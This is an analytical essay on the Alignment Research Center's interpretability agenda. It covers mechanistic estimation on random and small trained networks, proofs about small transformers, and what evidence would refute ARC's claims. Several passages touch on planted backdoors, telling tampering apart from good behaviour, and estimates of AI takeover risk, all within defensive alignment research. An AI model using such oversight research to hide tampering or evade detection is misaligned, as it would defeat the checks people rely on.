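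The method does especially well on rare events. For probabilities below 1/N, sampling with N runs is worse than guessing zero. One test estimated the probability that the input to a neuron in the last layer exceeded a high threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs, the mechanistic estimate had a typical error of under 30% when that probability was about one in 570,000.

### Deeper random networks

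Depth remains a serious problem even in untrained networks. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a public contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks within a fixed compute budget. Contestants could use any method. The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organizers then switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance. Submissions closed in October 2026.

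A contestant's account of the first phase, jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running*, suggests that the analytic methods did not lose because of poor implementation. One team replaced every approximation in the standard analytic method with the exact value, and even this version would have finished only about fifth. In the contestant's comparison at other network sizes, sampling overtook the analytic method at about 24 layers for networks 64 neurons wide, but only beyond 48 layers for networks 1,024 neurons wide.

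Two teams also found by trial and error that, in untrained networks, multiplying the analytic estimate by about 0.992 made it three times better. Nobody has derived that number, though on ARC's view a regularity of this kind must have a reason.

These random networks have no training history, so they have no learned structure and the estimator needs no advice about it. The results are good evidence that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling in some cases, but they don't test the claim that training history explains what a network does. For trained networks, Wu and colleagues expect the estimator to need access to the course of training.

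One of their experiments hints at what happens once training starts. They used the mechanistic estimate to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. They suggest this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

### A network with one trained layer

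In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center set itself a problem that is the closest thing to a direct test of the history claim. The network has one very wide hidden layer with fixed random weights, and gradient descent trains only the second layer to match some target function. The task is to find an algorithm that reads the full transcript of this training, in time proportional to its length, and writes advice that lets an estimator match sampling.

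Before the final activation function, the output is

f(x) = v1 · φ(w1 · x) + v2 · φ(w2 · x) + ...,

with one term for each hidden neuron. Here w1, w2 and so on are the random weights, φ is the activation function, and v1, v2 and so on are the trained weights. Cumulant propagation isn't reliable for this network, since training might choose the v's so that the high-order cumulants, which the method drops, are the largest.

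ARC's alternative is to approximate f by a polynomial and use tables of its coefficients, one for each degree, as the advice. With 10 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the table for degree 6 has a million entries, about as many as there are trained weights, so it fits in the advice. The estimator must then calculate the cumulants of f from the tables, which involves an infinite sum over ways of combining them.

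ARC believes that an algorithm can learn the tables in parallel with gradient descent. This is plausible because f is a sum in which each trained weight appears once. If an update changes the v's slightly, each table changes by a sum of the same kind, which the algorithm can add to the table. The infinite sum is harder. If the hidden layer is vastly larger than the input, the estimator has time to approximate the sum by brute force. For layers that are large but not that large, ARC reported substantial partial progress in 2025 but no complete method. It has not published one since, and in 2026 Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks as an open challenge.

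Even a complete solution would be a limited test. The finished weights determine f, and therefore the tables, so the transcript adds no information about them. Watching the training could only make the tables easier to compute. A solution would show that an explanation can grow along with a network, which ARC needs for its inductive step, but not that watching is ever necessary. The problem would be much harder if both layers were trained, because each hidden neuron's contribution would then change in a more complicated way.

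The Alignment Research Center has also had to revise its idea of using a compressed description of the weights as advice. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the idea doesn't quite work as stated because a network might, for example, begin by applying a one-way function to its own weights. The structure that matters could then be in the function's output and not in the weights.

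### Finding the second-largest number

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The networks it has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and are trained to output the position of the second-largest. The researchers worked from the finished weights.

The smallest of these networks has two neurons and 10 weights. It reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. A version that ARC built by hand shows the method. After the network reads the first number, a, the first neuron holds a if a is positive, and the second holds −a if a is negative. After the network reads the second number, b, the first neuron holds b − a if b is larger, and the second holds a − b if a is larger. If a = 3 and b = 5, the first neuron holds 2 and the second holds 0, so the network answers that the first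 number is smaller.

The hand-built version is always right, while the trained one has learned a slightly inaccurate form of the same subtraction and errs about once in 13,000 tries. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the network's output is a simple weighted difference of a and b within each of a few regions. In most regions the weights differ in a direction that can't cause errors. In the other two, the weights should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, so the network makes mistakes there when a and b are almost the same. Calculating the error rate from that mismatch takes a handful of operations, while estimating it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

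Surprise accounting gives a total of about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for comparisons in the regions that can't cause errors, and 22 for the near-equality in the other two regions. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimization done in training, and considers the network fully understood.

The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking its regions one by one would already take too many steps to count as an explanation, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of steps. Their estimate of the network's accuracy roughly matches the accuracy found by sampling, and they believe they more or less understand the network.

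They have not managed the same for a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They do understand some of its 16 neurons:

- One holds the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent.
- Another holds the amount by which the most recent number exceeds that maximum, or 0 if it doesn't.
- A third holds the largest number so far, minus the most recent.
- Two more each hold the largest number so far, leaving out one particular earlier number, minus the most recent.

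One way to find the second-largest number in a list is to leave out each number in turn and take the maximum of the rest. For the list 4, 9, 7, this gives 9, 7 and 9, and the maximum that differs from the others, 7, is the second-largest number. ARC built a 22-neuron network by hand that computes all ten such maximums for a list of ten numbers, and it is right 99% of the time. But the trained network has only 16 neurons. The descriptions of five of them are approximate, and the researchers have no good way to calculate how the errors build up. Most of the other 11 are densely connected and don't correspond to anything in the hand-built network.

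People outside ARC have since described more of the network's behaviour, such as how the pattern of active neurons encodes how long ago the largest number appeared. Much of this comes from observing the network run, so it doesn't yet provide an estimate deduced from the weights. ARC writes that even matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

A network this small takes very little time to train, and someone could save every update. ARC's published analysis uses none of that history, so its failure on 432 weights doesn't count against the claim that training history explains what a network does. The failure does show how hard it is to explain a trained network from its weights, even when the task is simple enough for a child and nobody has tried to hide how the network works.

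### Proofs about small transformers

Another approach is to prove that a network is accurate. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues did this for small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time, while proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Between these extremes, they found that understanding more of the network's structure allowed shorter proofs of the same guarantee.

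However, the guarantees became weaker as the proofs became shorter, because a proof has to bound every interaction. Suppose 100 small effects each add or subtract 1. If they are independent, their total is typically around 10, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a total of 100. The Alignment Research Center's own analysis of the same transformer follows one of the proofs but estimates such effects instead of bounding them, and comes much closer to the true accuracy.

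Later in 2024 Wilson Wu and others applied the method to networks that had learned the multiplication table of a mathematical group. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. These guarantees again come from the finished weights.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on rare behaviour in somewhat larger networks, language models with one to four layers. The task was to estimate the chance of a very unlikely output. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce that output did better than methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated from it. Both kinds of method beat plain sampling. In these trained models, unlike in shallow random networks, the better methods still relied on running the model on selected inputs.

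### Watching mechanisms form

Other researchers have used training history directly by examining copies of a network saved during training. In the best-known case, from 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network soon memorized its training examples but failed on new ones. Thousands of steps later, it fairly suddenly began to get the new ones right.

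"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" shows from the finished weights that a network trained on modular addition treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles with trigonometric formulas. It also measures how much copies of the network saved during training relied on this method. The mechanism had been growing steadily long before performance on new examples suddenly improved, which happened when the network lost what it had memorized.

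The training history therefore showed that the mechanism formed gradually and that memorization came first, which the finished weights could not show. But it didn't show how the network adds. Nanda and colleagues had to work that out from the finished weights before they knew what to look for in the earlier copies. ARC's plan would need to do the reverse and find the mechanism from the record of training.

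A 2025 study by George Wang and colleagues came somewhat closer to this. They measured how the parts of a small language model respond to slight changes in the mix of training data, and plotted the results at successive points in training. The plots showed the model forming a known mechanism for continuing repeated sequences and a previously undescribed structure for counting spaces. This connects internal structure to the data that shaped it. However, researchers can make the same measurements on a single saved copy of the model, including the last, so the history mainly adds the order in which structures appear. Plots of this kind also don't allow researchers to calculate how often the model will make a given mistake.

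A stronger test would need a network that researchers can explain by following its training but can't explain with similar effort from its finished weights, and none of these studies provides one.

### From ten weights to a trillion

The largest trained network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights, while the largest language models have trillions. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that we "seem to have no hope" of explaining the performance of such models any time soon.

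| Network | How much has been explained | Role of training history |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 256 wide, 2 to 4 hidden layers | Average output, more accurately than by sampling | There is none |
| Random, 256 wide, 32 layers | Partly; the best contest methods tended to use sampling | There is none |
| Two layers, only the second trained | Partly; the method is incomplete | Would supply the advice |
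| Second-largest number, 10 weights | Fully | Not used |
| Second-largest number, 32 weights | More or less fully | Not used |
| Second-largest number, 432 weights | Partly; 5 of 16 neurons, and no estimate that matches sampling | Not used |
| Small transformers that pick the largest number | Partly; proven lower limits and a closer estimate of accuracy | Not used |
| One-layer transformer that adds with remainders | The main mechanism | Showed when the mechanism formed |
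| Large language models | No estimate of overall performance from the weights | Not used for such an estimate |

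## What would count against the claim

We would expect the gap between a network with 32 weights and one with trillions if ARC is wrong, but also if ARC is right and has barely started. To tell which, we need to know what results would refute the existence, findability and history claims, or at least make them harder to believe.

### Circuits that have no reason

The existence claim has a formal version, the computational no-coincidence conjecture. To refute it, someone would have to show that every fast verifier V either rejects some circuits that have the surprising property P, whatever short advice string it is given, or accepts more than 1% of random circuits. One such rejected circuit isn't enough, because the conjecture only limits how V's running time and advice length grow with the size of the circuit. The exceptions would have to keep appearing among larger and larger circuits.

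The conjecture allows V to wrongly accept up to 1% of random circuits, so a refutation would have to show that any V that accepts all the circuits with P makes more mistakes than that. A proof that NP differs from coNP would show only that any such V accepts some circuits without P, and those might all be untypical. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's post about the conjecture, Hilton makes a comparison with long random strings of bits. We can be confident that between 49.9% and 50.1% of the bits in such a string are 0, even though a few strings fall outside that range.

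Manufacturing exceptions wouldn't refute the conjecture either. Suppose a fast program turns any short seed into a circuit that has P for no visible reason. The seed can then serve as the advice, because V can rerun the program and check that it produces the same circuit. This defence is sound, but it shows how little the conjecture requires, since the advice records where the circuit came from and nothing about how it works. Neyman acknowledges in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* that V might rely on advice that doesn't point to any structure.

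The conjecture could also be refuted because of a flaw in its formal statement, which would settle little. If 2% of random circuits had P, V would have to accept all of them and would exceed its 1% allowance. The conjecture would then be false, but only because P was never very surprising. ARC's researchers say they would then have to abandon this version. A flaw could also make the conjecture trivially true. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two other bits are both 1, so a circuit built only from these gates turns an input of all zeros into an output of all zeros. No such circuit has P, so a V that rejects everything would satisfy the conjecture. Neyman's definition avoids this by allowing other gates. He thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an uninteresting reason than to be false for an uninteresting reason. If he is right, a refutation would be more informative than a proof.

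De Bona's result in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* could be used to refute the conjecture indirectly. The conjecture would be false if someone proved the Reduction-Regularity assumption and also proved that every suitable V wrongly accepts more than, say, one in a million of the circuits without P. De Bona suggests that experiments might support the assumption, though they couldn't prove it.

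According to a member of ARC, many theoretical computer scientists already think the conjecture is false. Without a refutation, though, the existence claim can only lose support gradually, as people keep failing to explain cases like the Hadamard matrices.

### Structure that is cheap to find and expensive to explain

The findability claim fails if some training procedure finds structure in time t, but finding any adequate explanation takes a multiple of t that grows without limit. Suppose a million steps of training produce a network that takes a billion steps to explain. That ratio of 1,000 would be impractical for a developer, but ARC's formal principle permits any fixed multiple. If a billion steps of training then produced a network that took 10^15 steps to explain, the ratio would have risen to a million. A proof that the ratio rises without limit, whatever method is used to find the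 explanation, would refute the claim.

A counterexample needs a search that reliably arrives at networks that succeed, but whose full record wouldn't let anyone with a similar amount of computing power figure out why they succeed. Familiar hard problems don't provide one. Suppose a network has to learn the parity of 100 secret bits among thousands of input bits, and one label in ten is wrong. Nobody knows a practical way to find the secret bits from examples, but training can't find them either, so there is no learned structure to explain. If the training program chose the bits itself, the explainer could read them in the record.

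Christiano wrote in *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) that he knew of no strong argument that explanations can always be found efficiently, and no compelling counterexample. Both were hard to produce partly because nobody had formally defined an explanation. A proof would have needed such a definition, and a counterexample would have had to rule out every string that might count as an explanation. Showing that no algorithm can find explanations quickly also means ruling out algorithms that nobody has thought of, which complexity theorists can rarely do without assuming that some other problem is hard.

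The claim covers any two clearly different mechanisms that lead to the same behaviour. If it proved false for some pairs, he thought ARC would look for something special about the difference between good behaviour and tampering. Methods that worked on some models would still be useful, and interpretability researchers could learn from the failures where the hardest problems are. But he thought ARC should move towards experiments if a decisive solution to alignment was clearly impossible.

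Neither a proof nor a clear counterexample seems to have appeared since, and in *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still treats findability as a bet. It is now clearer what a counterexample would have to show, because the train-and-explain inequality sets how accurate the estimate must be and how long the explainer may take. The remaining gap is that "mechanistic" still has no formal definition.

Since Christiano describes findability as a hypothesis about scaling, researchers could also test it by measurement. They would train networks of increasing size, record the computation needed to explain each one, and see whether that computation grew faster than the computation used in training. Nobody can make these measurements yet. ARC's researchers explained their smallest networks largely by hand, which doesn't show how long an algorithm would take. In the comments on his post, Christiano writes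 that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" by its own standard of exhaustive understanding.

### The transcript against the weights

To test the history claim separately, researchers would train a network, then give one explainer the full training transcript and another only the final weights. Each explainer would write an advice string of the same maximum length, using no more computation than training took. The same estimator would then use each string to answer the same random questions. The researchers would repeat this for many seeds and several network sizes, then compare the estimator's errors and the computation each explainer needed to reach a given accuracy.

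If the two explainers did equally well on every kind of network, the training history would not have helped. Findability could still be true, and ARC's plan would become easier to use, because developers could explain old models whose records they had lost. The history claim would be supported only if the explainer with the transcript succeeded where the other failed. Even then, someone might later write a better explainer for finished weights, so the evidence would depend on how hard people had tried. If both failed, the reason might be that the explainers were bad.

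A fair test also needs networks that nobody tampered with and that people have failed to explain from their weights. ARC's network with 432 weights is one example, and saving all its weights after each of a million updates would take less than two gigabytes. If the transcript included the source of the random numbers, it would make a planted backdoor easy to explain, but this would show little about ordinary training. ARC's problem with one trained layer is also unsuitable, because an explainer can calculate the tables of coefficients directly from the finished weights. With 10 inputs, a million hidden neurons and a million coefficients, this takes about 10^12 multiplications, roughly as many as running the network on 100,000 examples.

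Neither Christiano's 2026 post nor Winer's account of ARC's research reports such a comparison. It is probably too early to run the test, because ARC has no general explainer of either kind for trained networks.

### Whether the claim can fail

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) could answer any of these failures by saying that the explanation, or the algorithm that finds it, has not been found yet. An example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* shows how easy this reply is to make. Winer estimates how many numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. He treats each number like a coin toss, which implies that the even and odd counts should differ by only about 33,000. He accepts that this assumption may be wrong, but argues that if it is, there is a heuristic argument that someone could supply as advice to correct the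 estimate.

The assumption has since held up. The Riemann hypothesis follows from the result that Alpöge and Claude proved, and it is equivalent to this difference growing barely faster than it would for coin tosses. But if the hypothesis had been false, ARC would have concluded that some unknown structure made the difference larger, so neither result would have counted against the existence claim.

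Scientists sometimes save good principles in the same way. When radioactive decay seemed to violate the conservation of energy, Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 that an unseen particle carried off the missing energy. Physicists detected the particle, the neutrino, in 1956. ARC can reasonably keep the existence claim after a few failures, because mathematicians have explained many surprises before. The findability claim is harder to defend this way, since a developer needs the explanation by the end of training.

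Matolcsi worried that ARC could also excuse a failure by calling whatever it couldn't explain an empirical regularity. ARC no longer allows this in purely computational systems, and in his 2026 reply in the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano describes its current answers as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable". Suppose we want to know how often a network wins at chess after losing its queen, and we have enough computation to play 10,000 games. Sampling typically estimates the winning probability to within half a percentage point. A mechanistic method that did worse would fail the test, whatever its designers thought of the explanation.

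Christiano's post contains an even bolder conjecture, that on every problem, mechanistic estimates improve faster with added computation than the best empirical method. One problem on which sampling provably stays ahead would refute it. If sampling has only stayed ahead so far, ARC can still reply that nobody has found the right estimator. It is therefore much easier for ARC's researchers to show that a particular method fails than for anyone to show that all methods must fail.

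### What an explanation is supposed to look like

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who helped extend ARC's early result on counting triangles, has objected that ARC builds too much on one idea of explanation. ARC's published diagram of its plans showed heuristic explanations supporting everything else, including anomaly detection and estimating the probability of rare disasters. Vaintrob thought it useful to study which parts of a network one can treat as independent or as noise. But he saw no strong evidence that such assumptions are the right foundation for interpreting networks in general, or that a theory of them would lead to the applications in the diagram.

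Vaintrob compared ARC's plan to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from simple programs like the Game of Life. Such programs can be interesting and even useful to physicists without being the foundation of physics. He also asked which independence assumption would suit the part of an image network that recognizes the random texture of a cat's fur. ARC had no proposal at that level of detail. Vaintrob suspected that real networks have special features, such as approximate symmetries or different behaviour at different scales, and that a good theory would have to start from those.

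Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda he had read, and said his reply didn't fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending the search for a mathematical notion of explanation that would let algorithms find and use explanations automatically. He was less attached to ARC's particular ideas about its form, and thought ARC had concentrated too much on the most specific of them. He wrote that ARC's research was already becoming less specific and included work on small networks. Vaintrob answered that mathematics has to fit the systems it describes. He said physicists developed some of their most powerful methods by working up from regularities they had observed in real materials, and would have got nowhere by analyzing magnets in complete generality.

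Vaintrob's criticism counts more against ARC's choice of methods than against the three claims, which accept any advice string as an explanation if it lets the estimator predict well enough. This also makes the claims harder to refute, because ARC can give up one form of explanation and try another. In 2025, ARC decided to concentrate on outperforming random sampling, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls a more concrete goal. That decision partly answers the criticism, because it gives ARC a way to notice when its preferred kind of explanation isn't working.

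### Odds and deadlines

ARC's researchers have also said what would discourage them. Winer wants good toy examples of turning structure into advice in simple models of computation, and warns that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". He sets no deadline, so it isn't clear how much failure would be enough.

Christiano gives less than even odds on findability, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of models trained on real data automatically and efficiently, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. Matolcsi had reported in 2025 that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10% to 20% chance. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example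 from 20% to 19.6%.

He also expects that if ARC is going to fail, it has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months of his return, between February and August 2027. This is less strict than a deadline. Suppose "significant" means one half, and the chance of success is 10%. If ARC has neither succeeded nor recognized failure by August 2027, the chance of eventual success should rise to about 18%, because ARC would have recognized failure by then in half of the cases where it fails. If ARC can't recognize failure, though, the absence of a recognized failure wouldn't raise the chance of success.

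ARC has missed a forecast of this kind before. In December 2022 Christiano expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations formally and on anomaly detection, which means checking whether a particular output has the usual explanation. He considered both more tractable than finding explanations. By the time Matolcsi left in January 2025, ARC had put aside the general formal language for explanations, and in 2026 anomaly detection still had no precise formulation.

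Little has happened since August 2026 to settle the matter. In mid-November, the newest post ARC listed was Winer's account of its research. ARC promised prizes of at least $100,000 for the later rounds of its public contest on random networks, but doesn't seem to have announced the winners.

A commenter on *Returning to ARC* described a private program that supposedly calculates the accuracy of ARC's 432-weight network from its weights. This would be stronger evidence against the claim if it held up. According to the commenter's AI-written summary, the network errs only when two numbers adjacent in rank are too close together, and adding up these errors gives an accuracy of 0.953019, exactly the figure from sampling.

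The exact match is a reason for doubt. Sampling has random error, and reducing it to the sixth decimal place would take more than 100 billion random inputs. The program may have sorted the errors in a sample into categories and added them up again, which would automatically reproduce the sampled accuracy. Christiano had just written that explaining ARC's collection of small networks would be a huge milestone. If someone did calculate this network's accuracy from its finished weights, using an amount of computation comparable to training, the result would support findability, and it would also be a case in which nobody needed the transcript.
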